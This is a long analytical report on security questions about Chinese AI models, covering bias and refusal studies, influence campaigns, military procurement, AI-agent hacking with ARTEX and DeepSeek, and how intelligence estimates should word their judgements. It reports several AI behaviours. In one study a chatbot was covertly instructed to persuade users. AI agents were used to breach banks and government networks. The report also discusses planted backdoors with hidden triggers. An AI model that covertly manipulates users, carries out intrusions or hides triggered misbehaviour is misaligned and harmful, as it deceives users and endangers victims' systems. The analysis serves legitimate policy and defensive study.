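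*Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026) compares how well 14 models serve speakers of minority languages. On one set of questions in Tibetan, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 79, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 60, DeepSeek V3.2 33, Qwen3-Max 27 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 19. On translation, DeepSeek did much better than Claude and GPT-5.1. Many of these models may serve Tibetan speakers poorly, but the Chinese models did not consistently do worse than the American ones. The low scores could also result from a shortage of Tibetan text rather than prejudice.

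American models discriminate on some tests. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers changed only the names on résumés and found racial and gender disparities in how GPT models ranked them. A large experiment on several models found that candidates with names associated with Black men scored lower than comparable candidates.

In data from Liu and colleagues, Chinese models refused 42% of requests that only expressed an opinion critical of a government and 24% of those that only expressed support for one, while American models refused almost none of either. When requests asked for help organizing people, the Chinese models refused 66% of the critical ones and 54% of the supportive ones, and the American models refused roughly 22% and 8%. Both groups therefore refused organizing help to a government's critics more often than to its supporters, by a similar margin,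 but only the Chinese models also refused simple expressions of criticism more often than expressions of support.

The format of a discrimination test can distort its results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of models' decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, found that a model's preference for whichever option came first or second, and the way testers handled ties, could have effects as large as the demographic effects the testers were trying to measure. Suppose a model picks the first of two equal applications 60% of the time. A tester who always put the Han applicant first would report a strong ethnic bias even though the model has none. Showing each pair in both orders solves this ordering problem.

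### Covert campaigns and the models behind them

The most detailed public evidence of a Chinese company building AI for propaganda comes from leaked documents. Vanderbilt University (2025) obtained nearly 400 pages from GoLaxy, a company that grew out of a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Vanderbilt's researchers concluded that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to The Record, the documents describe collecting social media data, building psychological profiles and using DeepSeek to run fake personas that talk like real people.

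GoLaxy's files also cover Americans, with profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other public figures, according to an essay by the Vanderbilt researchers quoted in Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*. The researchers wrote that GoLaxy's active campaigns seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab later analyzed GoLaxy's Taiwan database and found about 23 million household registration records. That is roughly one for every person on the island.

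The profiles are good evidence of preparation, but a company's internal papers may exaggerate how well its product works. According to Defense One (2025), there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls GoLaxy, though researchers said the company had worked with senior intelligence, Party and military bodies. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) notes that GoLaxy denies any government affiliation.

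AI companies can see some propaganda campaigns because the propagandists use their products. In the three months before June 2025, OpenAI disrupted ten malicious operations, four of which probably began in China, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). One of them, which OpenAI named "Sneer Review", used ChatGPT to write short comments.

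In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described the banning of an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on what the police called "cyber special operations". These reports suggested that the police had gone ahead with the campaign without ChatGPT. They also described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which ran AI models, "especially Chinese ones", on its own computers. Its tactics included impersonating US officials to intimidate critics.

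That June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two campaigns that did use ChatGPT. One posted comments and comic strips blaming data centers for Americans' electricity bills. OpenAI thought its operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts drew little or no response. OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centers and one network of accounts had also spread false claims about its products. However, it did not exaggerate the campaigns' reach.

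In these cases, Chinese operators with apparent links to the state have aimed covert campaigns at Americans and have used Chinese models, but no single case clearly involves both. The two campaigns aimed at American politics used an American model, and the operations that reportedly relied on Chinese models mostly targeted dissidents or people in Asia.

The published record also probably overstates the importance of American models to these campaigns. OpenAI can read what a propagandist types into ChatGPT, but nobody outside the operation sees what he types into a copy of Qwen on his own computer. The intelligence agencies could fill some of this gap by getting inside the operators' networks. Investigators can also study the posts, but they usually can't tell from a short comment which model wrote it.

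### How many minds a slanted chatbot could change

The best evidence on covert persuasion comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment in which 3,160 American voters used a chatbot the researchers had built on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four ordinary weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue with some participants about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. It took whichever side the participant had opposed. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

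One open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point in the intended direction, and the true effect could have been zero.

The covert version failed partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned. This was despite participants being paid to use the chatbot and the researchers adding features that steered them toward economic topics. When basic income did come up, a passing remark persuaded people much less than a full discussion did. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

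A full discussion with AI can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including world champions. People who talked with an AI also gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who had a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised giving by 7 pence. The AI seemed to persuade more because it made more factual claims. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than coached debaters.

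When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on giving was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

Suppose 10 million Americans use a Chinese chatbot that covertly argues for a policy at every opportunity. If the 1-point estimate held, the policy would gain about 100,000 supporters, though the margin of error runs from a loss of supporters to a gain of 370,000. That could matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. But their participants were paid to keep chatting, and the researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. Opinions would probably change less on a polarizing subject such as abortion.

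Slanted answers about Taiwan would reach only users who ask about Taiwan. If 1% of the 10 million did, and they were persuaded as easily as in the open conversations, Beijing's position would initially gain about 21,000 supporters. About 3,000 would remain after ten months if the effect faded as quickly as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Even these figures are probably too high, because a model that gives an official talking point usually doesn't argue for it.

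Neither experiment measured the effect of omitting information. A student who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist does not learn who he was, but her opinions stay the same, so an opinion survey would not detect the effect. Pan and Xu's results suggest that Chinese models withhold information in this way more often than they argue for a cause.

Averages over millions of users can also hide effects on the few whose opinions matter most. A diplomat's assistant who uses a model to draft policy options could pass the model's leanings on to someone with power. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, which compared models' foreign policy advice, found that DeepSeek-V3 tended to recommend escalation. Beijing has no obvious reason to want a rival to get that advice, so the tendency may be an accident of training, but it could do more harm than a talking point about Taiwan.

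Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, which helps investigators. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors regularly send the same prompts to a chatbot and look for changes. For Chinese models, the auditors should start well before Taiwan's election in January 2028 because they will need a record of normal answers, which already differ between versions of Kimi and between DeepSeek releases. CAISI is an obvious candidate for the job, but its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covered only capability and cost and reported no test of official narratives.

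## Assessing military ties and misuse by others

China's armed forces have tried to buy systems that run DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to purchase notices that two House committees examined. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks and several foreign governments in autumn 2026. Neither finding shows that a developer helped the military or the hackers, since anyone can download these models.

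### What each kind of evidence proves

Analysts outside government usually have to infer military ties from public records, which all leave something important open.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Military purchase notice | A unit wanted a particular model | Whether the unit got it, used it or dealt with the developer |
| Patent | An inventor described a military use | Whether anyone built it |
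| Research paper | People near the military are exploring an idea | Whether commanders have adopted it |
| Share register | Who owns the company | Whether the owners give it orders |
| US restriction listing | Officials thought they had grounds to act | How good their evidence was |
| Official claim based on secret sources | Officials are willing to assert it publicly | Whether the sources are right |

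Purchase notices are probably the most useful of these records, because a unit has to describe what it wants clearly enough for companies to bid. *Red Lines* cites a CSET analysis of PLA purchasing data that found growing use of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, including for some intelligence tasks. Newer vendors that reported no state ownership made up 70% of the entities that won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. That figure doesn't show what share of the money they received. It also doesn't show that the AI developers themselves work for the PLA, because a contractor that installs a DeepSeek model on a military server may have had no contact with DeepSeek.

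Patents and papers are weaker evidence. Beihang University, an important research partner of the PLA, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms, but the inventors may never have flown such a swarm. In a study of such material, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) warned that the sources do not necessarily represent official PLA policy.

Ownership is even harder to interpret. WireScreen (2026), which traces Chinese corporate records, studied five AI start-ups and found that each had a different mix of money from founders, technology companies and the state. If state money is this common, a state shareholder is weak evidence that a company works for the military.

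### Supplier or download?

The House committees' evidence on DeepSeek is mostly purchase notices. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that a notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a military cyber range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In January, the military had sought servers for a command information system on which developers could work with DeepSeek and Qwen. Another July notice was for a model to help write medical records. The committees reported no case of the military using DeepSeek in a real operation.

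A May 2026 request, the most informative about the developers, named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models and required them to work on an internal network without internet access. A military unit can meet that condition with downloaded copies, so none of the four companies needed to know about the project. Researchers linked to the PLA have also adapted Meta's Llama, but that doesn't make Meta a supplier to the Chinese military.

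The evidence of military ties is stronger for the Chinese security company KnownSec. According to WireScreen, a wholly owned subsidiary of the company has won dozens of contracts with PLA cyber units. Equivalent evidence for DeepSeek would be a contract, a payment, or proof that its engineers had adapted a model to military data or delivered a version unavailable to the public.

This distinction matters a lot for sanctions. Punishing a supplier might deprive the PLA of engineers and future versions, while punishing DeepSeek would not remove copies the PLA already has. The distinction matters much less for estimating military strength, because the PLA can use a good model however it got it. *Red Lines* judges Chinese models good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning. It considers them immature for wider use, partly because weapons lack the computing hardware to run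 large models and because jamming and damaged sensors make current AI unreliable in battle.

### The case against Z.ai

The evidence of state ties is stronger for Z.ai, which US officials still call Zhipu. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so American firms need a license to export controlled technology to it. The department said the company's AI research advances China's military modernization. Z.ai replied that the decision had no factual basis.

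The listing does not prohibit Americans from using GLM models. According to Base's *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd*, Z.ai was also not on the Treasury Department's main sanctions list in April 2026. Being on that list would have barred most dealings with the company.

The newest claim, in an annex to the committees' November 2026 report, is that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, according to Prokerala. The committees understand the bureau's work to include cyber espionage and intercepting communications. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

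Repeated visits by a cyber espionage unit were probably more than courtesy calls. The visitors may have been buying a product, since the military had sought GLM models for an office network in October 2024. They could also have been asking for early access to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, or for the software flaws the model had found. A purchase would make Z.ai an ordinary military vendor, but if the company had handed over unknown flaws, it would be taking part in espionage. To find evidence of this, the agencies could check whether Chinese hackers had exploited flaws found by GLM-5.3 while they were supposedly known only to Z.ai.

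Another reported tie is much weaker. On 30 September 2026, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned universities about a Chinese institute called CGTRI. MI5 says CGTRI funds research for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Bloomberg then identified four Z.ai co-founders as participants in a project that CGTRI partly funded (EconoTimes, *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5*, 2026). MI5's alert did not mention Z.ai or the project. MI5 also said that more than 100 academics with British links had worked on CGTRI projects (Stan, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*, 2026). Presumably most of them did not think they were working for a spy agency, and the same could be true of the four founders. China rejected the whole alert as fabricated.

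*Red Lines* adds that Z.ai gets much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises. That gives the state commercial leverage over the company, but these enterprises include ordinary businesses such as banks and power companies. The public evidence makes it likely that Z.ai has some relationship with the Chinese military. It doesn't show that Z.ai has built anything for an operation or altered its public models at the military's request. Someone running GLM-5.2 on their own server therefore has more reason to worry about its measured weaknesses than about the visits.

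### Selling intelligence on US forces

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, some Chinese companies combined AI with public data to sell information that they said could "expose" US movements. Some had links to the PLA, according to a Washington Post story that the Daily Herald reprinted as *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. One of the companies, MizarVision, tracked the American buildup with commercial satellite pictures. Kyiv Post's *Chinese AI Firms Track US Troop Movements in Iran War* reports that MizarVision holds a Chinese military standard certificate, although it is not officially part of the military.

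On 8 May the State Department sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies over imagery that it said enabled Iranian strikes on American forces, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. According to The Space Review, MizarVision was accused of publishing information about US military activity, and Earth Eye, another of the sanctioned companies, of providing imagery to Iran.

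Newsgd, a Chinese news site, called the allegations against MizarVision baseless and said the company simply provides commercial mapping services. It argued that the company's pictures seemed to come from American and European providers such as Vantor and Airbus, which were already selling them. That is a reasonable argument that the pictures weren't secret, but it doesn't show that publishing them was harmless. A free, public picture with every aircraft labeled could save Iranian analysts hours of work. Investigators could compare the times of MizarVision's posts with the times of the strikes to at least rule out the posts that came too late to help.

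Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testified to the House select committee that Iran had attacked Americans with "weapons systems powered by Chinese AI technology", but his footnote cites the Post story, which was about companies marketing intelligence. The episode is also poor evidence about the chatbots and coding models that American companies are adopting, because finding aircraft in satellite pictures is mainly a job for image-recognition software.

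### The South Korean breaches

The best-documented case of criminal misuse is the hacking of several South Korean banks, which came to light on 30 September 2026. By 14 October, the country's Financial Services Commission had counted 16 affected financial firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Shinhan Bank said the attack affected about 25,000 customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*).

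Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese program that directs AI agents to look for ways into a network. Security specialists use such programs to test their clients' defenses. ARTEX can automatically search for vulnerabilities and plan how to use them to get in, but it needs a language model to interpret what it finds.

The evidence about which model the attacker used comes from CrowdStrike, which studied his infrastructure and records of his AI coding sessions. According to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), CrowdStrike said he ran ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. It said he also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model, in separate sessions of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

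His identity is much less certain. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike thought he might be a financially motivated 26-year-old in Guangdong province but could not confirm the link. CrowdStrike's own report is titled *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), but a trade magazine's headline called the attacker a "Chinese Hacker". These accounts give no sign that the Chinese government was involved.

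AI probably helped the attacker work faster and reach more targets more than it added to his skill. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, nearly a quarter. When so many firms have weaknesses, an attacker gains a lot from a tool that can keep trying one after another. The "Flash" label usually denotes a developer's faster and cheaper model, so he may not have needed DeepSeek's best model.

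South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI had made hacking easy "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The bank hacks may not be a good example of this, because one of CrowdStrike's clues was a security researcher's résumé in a Claude Code session. If the résumé belongs to the attacker, he already had professional skills.

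The chairmen of the two House committees called the breaches "an early warning" in their report on Chinese models. The case supports a warning about AI-assisted hacking better than one about Chinese models in particular, because the attacker also used an American model and an American coding tool, and he might have run ARTEX with another model if DeepSeek had been unavailable.

### The same tool in an espionage campaign

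On 29 October CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), about a hacking group that it links to China. The group used ARTEX AI agents with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organizations, and part of the campaign was aimed at 19 American organizations in fields such as semiconductors, defense and nuclear power. CrowdStrike said the group had broken deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

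This campaign is some of the clearest public evidence that hackers linked to China have used a Chinese model against American targets. CrowdStrike's evidence was unusually direct because the attackers' control server sometimes exposed their files and their AI agents' transcripts. But neither Bot Mutiny's account nor the news story it drew on cited confirmation from a government or a victim. Like the Korean breaches, the campaign does not show that DeepSeek cooperated.

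ARTEX is open source, and within about a month both a suspected thief and a suspected espionage group had used it with DeepSeek. Finding that combination on a hacked network is therefore weak evidence of who was responsible. A North Korean or Russian group could use the same software and leave the same traces.

### Defenders use the models too

When Hugging Face investigated its July 2026 break-in, safeguards on the American models Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic, blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's security team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. SC Media reports that the attacker had taken more than 17,000 actions, which would have been a lot for people to review by hand.

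Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that the company also used it to detect the breach, but SC Media credits the detection to Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring system.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models let them work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this argument, but the blocked requests are a good example of the problem. American companies could reduce it by giving verified security teams access to less restricted models, though a small hospital might still struggle to get verified during an attack.

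### Measuring added harm

An estimate that counted every attack involving a Chinese model would overstate the harm those models cause, because some attacks would have happened anyway. The added harm is the difference between the harm attackers do with the model and the harm they would do with the best alternative they could get. Suppose a criminal gang could attack banks in three ways (the numbers that follow are invented).

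| What the gang uses | Banks attacked in a month | Share breached | Banks breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking tools | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| An American model | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| A Chinese model | 400 | 5% | 20 |

The gang breaches 20 banks with the Chinese model but would have breached 15 with the American one, so the Chinese model's added harm is only five breaches. If the American provider noticed the gang and closed its account on the first day, the gang would have to return to ordinary tools, with which it would breach two banks. The Chinese model's added harm would then be 18 breaches. The added harm therefore depends heavily on how well American companies can keep criminals off their services.

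They do not always succeed. *Red Lines* recounts that a likely Chinese group used one of Anthropic's models to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. It argues that locally hosted Chinese models are worse because American defenders cannot monitor them or cut them off. The same is true of any open-weight model, including American ones, so the comparison should include the best American open-weight model as an alternative.

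*Red Lines* also recommends that the government judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. That approach is right for a bank planning its defenses, which has to withstand an attack whichever model the criminals use. Officials deciding whether to restrict a Chinese model need to know how much harm it adds beyond what other models already allow, because that is the most a restriction could prevent. It would prevent less than that, since criminals would keep the copies they already have.

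The agencies could measure part of this difference. They could build networks with the same flaws as the Korean banks' networks, then run ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, giving each model the same time and budget. If gpt-oss broke into about as many networks as DeepSeek, the Chinese model added little. The networks should have people defending them, unlike the ones on which Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro. The testers should also count refusals, because a closed model that refuses half of the cyber tasks it is given is less useful to a criminal than its ability suggests. Martin reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's.

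The same reasoning applies to the benefits. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face only as far as it outperformed the next-best model the team could have run, which might have been an American open-weight one. An estimate that counted the full benefit of every defensive use but only the added harm of every attack would make Chinese models look safer than they are.

Experiments cannot show which models criminals will choose, so the agencies could collect model names from hackers' exposed servers and track how the mix changes. If attackers moved to Chinese models soon after American companies tightened their safeguards, they would probably be getting something from those models that they could no longer get elsewhere. The sample would be biased toward careless hackers, because careful ones do not leave their transcripts exposed to security companies such as CrowdStrike.

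## Writing the judgements: likelihood, confidence and dissent

The agencies have to summarise their evidence in a few sentences that a busy official will not misread, and show where any agency disagrees. The rules for this are public and mostly sensible, and many date from the years after the Iraq estimate.

### From terms of reference to release

An estimate starts with one of the NIC's national intelligence officers, who writes the terms of reference, assigns the drafting and sets a schedule. The agencies comment on the terms of reference before anyone drafts the estimate. *The 2007 NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013) says the officer may write the draft or borrow an analyst, most often from the CIA. Treverton wrote this history for the CIA and later chaired the NIC.

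ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* (2008), the directive that sets out the NIC's powers, lets the officer see all the intelligence on the subject and require any intelligence agency to contribute analysis. That power does not extend to CAISI, so the officer would have to ask the Commerce Department for CAISI's unpublished test results.

After the NIC criticizes the draft, each agency reviews it separately. Agency representatives then meet to go through it line by line. These meetings can get heated. Treverton recounts that at one in the 1990s, an agency's representative demanded to know whom an NIC editor represented, and the editor replied, "I represent the English language." The representatives also assign a confidence level to each key judgement, according to Rosenbach and Peritz (2009) in a Harvard memo for members of Congress.

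The agencies that collected the intelligence also check how the drafters have used it, a step the NIC made compulsory after Iraq. Test results in an estimate on Chinese AI would need the same check, because a drafter could easily report a jailbreak rate as if it measured hijacking. The NIC may also ask outside experts for comments, and many of the people who know most about this subject work at universities and AI companies. Finally, the agency heads meet as the National Intelligence Board, chaired by the DNI, to approve the text.

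These stages have no standard timetable, but accounts of two 2007 estimates give some idea of how long they take. Treverton's history covers the Iran estimate, and OODA Loop, a security news site, covers the one on terrorist threats to the United States.

| Stage | Estimate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference and drafting | Terrorism, October 2006 to May 2007 | About seven months |
| Line-by-line coordination | Terrorism | Several days of meetings |
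| Line-by-line coordination | Iran | Several rounds of several days each |
| Checking late intelligence | Iran, June to November 2007 | About five months |
| Approval by agency heads | Iran, 27 November | One meeting |
| Delivery to Congress | Iran, 1 December | Four days after approval |
| Public release of key judgements | Iran, 3 December | Two days after delivery |

Neither account gives a time for outside review. The total time to produce an estimate varies a lot. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee described a normal track of four to eight weeks and a fast one of two to three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But the officer in charge of the Iraq estimate had told the committee that estimates normally "take months to put together". The Iran estimate took 17 months by the Council's count, or about a year if counted from the date Treverton gives for the decision to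 write it. The 180-day deadline in H.R. 6909 would be tight but possible to meet.

### Keeping it current

A timescale of months is too long for any judgement that depends on the latest model. Between early July and the end of October 2026, for example, Chinese developers released three models that were better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

Other judgements would last much longer. In the scope note to the Iran estimate, the National Intelligence Council (2007) wrote that the estimate's ten-year horizon suited capabilities better than intentions. For Chinese AI, a long horizon probably suits intentions better, because a benchmark score can go out of date in weeks, while Chinese law and the Party's wish to control political speech change slowly.

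The drafters could therefore put the judgements that change slowly in the main text and the test results in a dated annex, which CAISI could update after each important release. To update the judgements themselves, the NIC can issue a "Memorandum to Holders", which takes account of new information without reassessing everything, as it did for Iran in 2005.

The agencies could agree in advance on indicators for when an update is due, each with a threshold and someone responsible for watching it. For example, the NIC might reopen its judgement on cyber capability if Britain's AISI measured a gap of less than two months or more than ten. Without a threshold, officials would have to argue over whether each new model justified an update.

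### The vocabulary of likelihood

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets the wording rules. Later amendments deal mainly with training and the ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. The current text has seven bands of likelihood and two sets of terms for them. Analysts must use these terms and should avoid mixing the two sets.

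| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Some of the bands are very wide. A "likely" event may be barely more probable than not, or four times as likely to happen as not. The lowest band runs only from 1% to 5%, but a backdoor in software that runs a power grid is five times as likely at the top of that band as at the bottom. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* calls for rethinking how analysts express probability. In the meantime, drafters could add a narrower range of figures where the stakes are high.

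Public documents on Chinese AI use this vocabulary loosely. The House select committee said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models, but "highly likely" is in neither set of terms. The distillation advisory uses the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". In an estimate, that "likely" would mean a 55 to 80% chance. But CISA, one of the three agencies that issued the advisory, is outside the intelligence community, and the agencies may have meant something less exact.

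An analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgement is separate from the likelihood of the event. An analyst who has examined a fair die can have high confidence that a six is very unlikely (about 17%) on the next roll. An analyst with one doubtful source may think an attack very likely but have low confidence in that view. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers easily confuse the two.

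The directive doesn't define high, moderate and low confidence, but the NIC defined them in the Iran estimate. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality, or that analysts can answer the question firmly. A high-confidence judgement is still "not a fact or a certainty", according to the estimate's text box. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but not well enough corroborated, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or questionable.

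### Sources, assumptions and alternatives

Analysts also have to describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether the source has a motive to mislead. For example, researchers at a competitor found that simple techniques defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards, and an official who reads that finding should also be told that it came from a competitor.

ODNI tells analysts to separate what their sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions. If an important judgement depends on an assumption, they must state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. For example, an analyst who judges an app from tests of a downloaded model is assuming that the app and the model behave alike.

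Analysts should also assess other plausible explanations, especially when the future is hard to predict or when an improbable event would do great harm. R1's insecure code, for example, has more than one plausible explanation. Analysts must also note significant disagreements between agencies and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. ODNI adds that they should not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

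### Two estimates that went badly

The National Intelligence Council wrote its estimate of Iraq's weapons programs in three weeks, as Congress prepared to vote on war. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had had no human sources in Iraq reporting on these programs since UN inspectors left in 1998. In its *Key Judgments* (2002), the National Intelligence Council nevertheless stated as fact that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". A few lines later it admitted that "we lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programs. If it had attached a likelihood to the first statement, it would have had to reconcile that statement with the second. It also used confidence levels without explaining what they meant, as researchers at the National Intelligence University have noted.

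The Senate committee also found a fault it called "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on earlier ones and left out the earlier doubts. If a conclusion depends on three steps, each with an 80% chance of being right given that the ones before it are right, the chance that all three are right is only 51%.

Some agencies had disagreed about Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw too little evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and doubted that a shipment of aluminum tubes was for enriching uranium. In the Energy Department Office of Intelligence's *Iraq* (2002), a technical note written weeks before the estimate, analysts also judged that the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but they thought other evidence showed that Iraq intended to revive the nuclear program. The Air Force, which has expertise in aircraft, doubted that Iraq's drones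 were for spreading biological agents.

The drafters put the State and Air Force objections in notes that a hurried reader could miss. In 2004 John McLaughlin, the acting intelligence chief, conceded that the key judgements had lacked adequate qualifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. He added that anyone who read the whole document would have found plenty to debate. That is a weak defense because officials often read only the key judgements. A later commission warned that vague wording can hide cases where the dissenting agency knows more than the majority. On a question about model weights, a small technical office could well know more than the CIA.

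The 2007 Iran estimate was much better work, but it still misled people. In 2005 the agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment 2007). A nearly final draft in June 2007 contained much the same judgement. Then new intelligence arrived, and analysts spent months checking it, partly in case Iran had planted it. The finished estimate had 140 pages, 1,500 source notes and an annex on other explanations. In it, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003.

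Intelligence officials were still repeating that conclusion in early 2012, and Treverton writes that it held up over time. If the team had had to finish by June, it would have missed the halt. Congress should therefore let the Director ask for more time if important evidence on Chinese AI arrives late.

The first sentence, which announced the halt, caused the trouble. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" to exclude Iran's declared work on enriching uranium. But that work would determine how soon Iran could build a bomb, and it was the main target of American policy. The agency heads put the halt first because it was the biggest change, and the standards required them to highlight changes. They also thought they were approving a secret document for officials who knew the subject.

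President Bush released the key judgements six days later, partly because he expected them to leak. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory". Bush wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded. Some of Bush's supporters accused the drafters of trying to influence policy.

Treverton advises drafters to assume that the key judgements will become public and to say prominently what those judgements do not cover. Otherwise, a hospital that heard only that planted backdoors were unlikely might conclude that a Chinese model was safe, even if it was easy to hijack.

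### A key judgement on backdoors

The two judgements that follow are illustrations. No agency wrote them, and the likelihoods are invented. The question is whether widely used Chinese models contain planted backdoors. A poor answer would be:

> We assess with high confidence that Chinese AI likely could contain backdoors that threaten American users.

No discovery could prove the sentence wrong. "Chinese AI" might mean a chatbot or a face-recognition camera. Any country's models could contain a backdoor, so adding "likely" to "could" gives the reader no information. "High confidence" suggests good evidence, but it's unclear whether the evidence concerns what a saboteur could do or what one has done. The sentence also combines a confidence level with a likelihood. "Backdoors" might include accidental flaws. "Threaten" implies a degree of harm that nobody has assessed, and "American users"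 covers both people who use an app and companies that run their own copies of a model.

A sound answer would be longer:

> We judge it very unlikely that the developer of any of the five Chinese open-weight models most used by US companies on 1 December 2026 deliberately trained it to misbehave when given a hidden trigger. We have low confidence in this judgement, because current tests miss many kinds of trigger and we have few sources inside the companies. The judgement does not cover ordinary security weaknesses, which are common, or changes a company could make to its hosted service. One agency judges the chance of deliberate training of this kind to be roughly even for models that write code, because it gives more weight to unexplained flaws in code for US agencies. We would judge such training more likely if testers found a trigger that repeatedly produced the same exploitable flaw.

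| Words | Reason for them |
|---|---|
| "very unlikely" | Gives a range, 5 to 20%, that readers can compare with other risks |
| "the developer", "deliberately trained" | Excludes poisoned web text, copies altered by strangers, and accidents |
| "any of the five" | One backdoored model would be enough to prove the judgement wrong |
| "open-weight", "most used by US companies" | Limits the judgement to models that American companies run |
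| "on 1 December 2026" | Later models need a new judgement |
| "misbehave when given a hidden trigger" | Defines a backdoor without using the term |
| "low confidence", "because" | Warns that the estimate could change a lot, and shows what to collect next |
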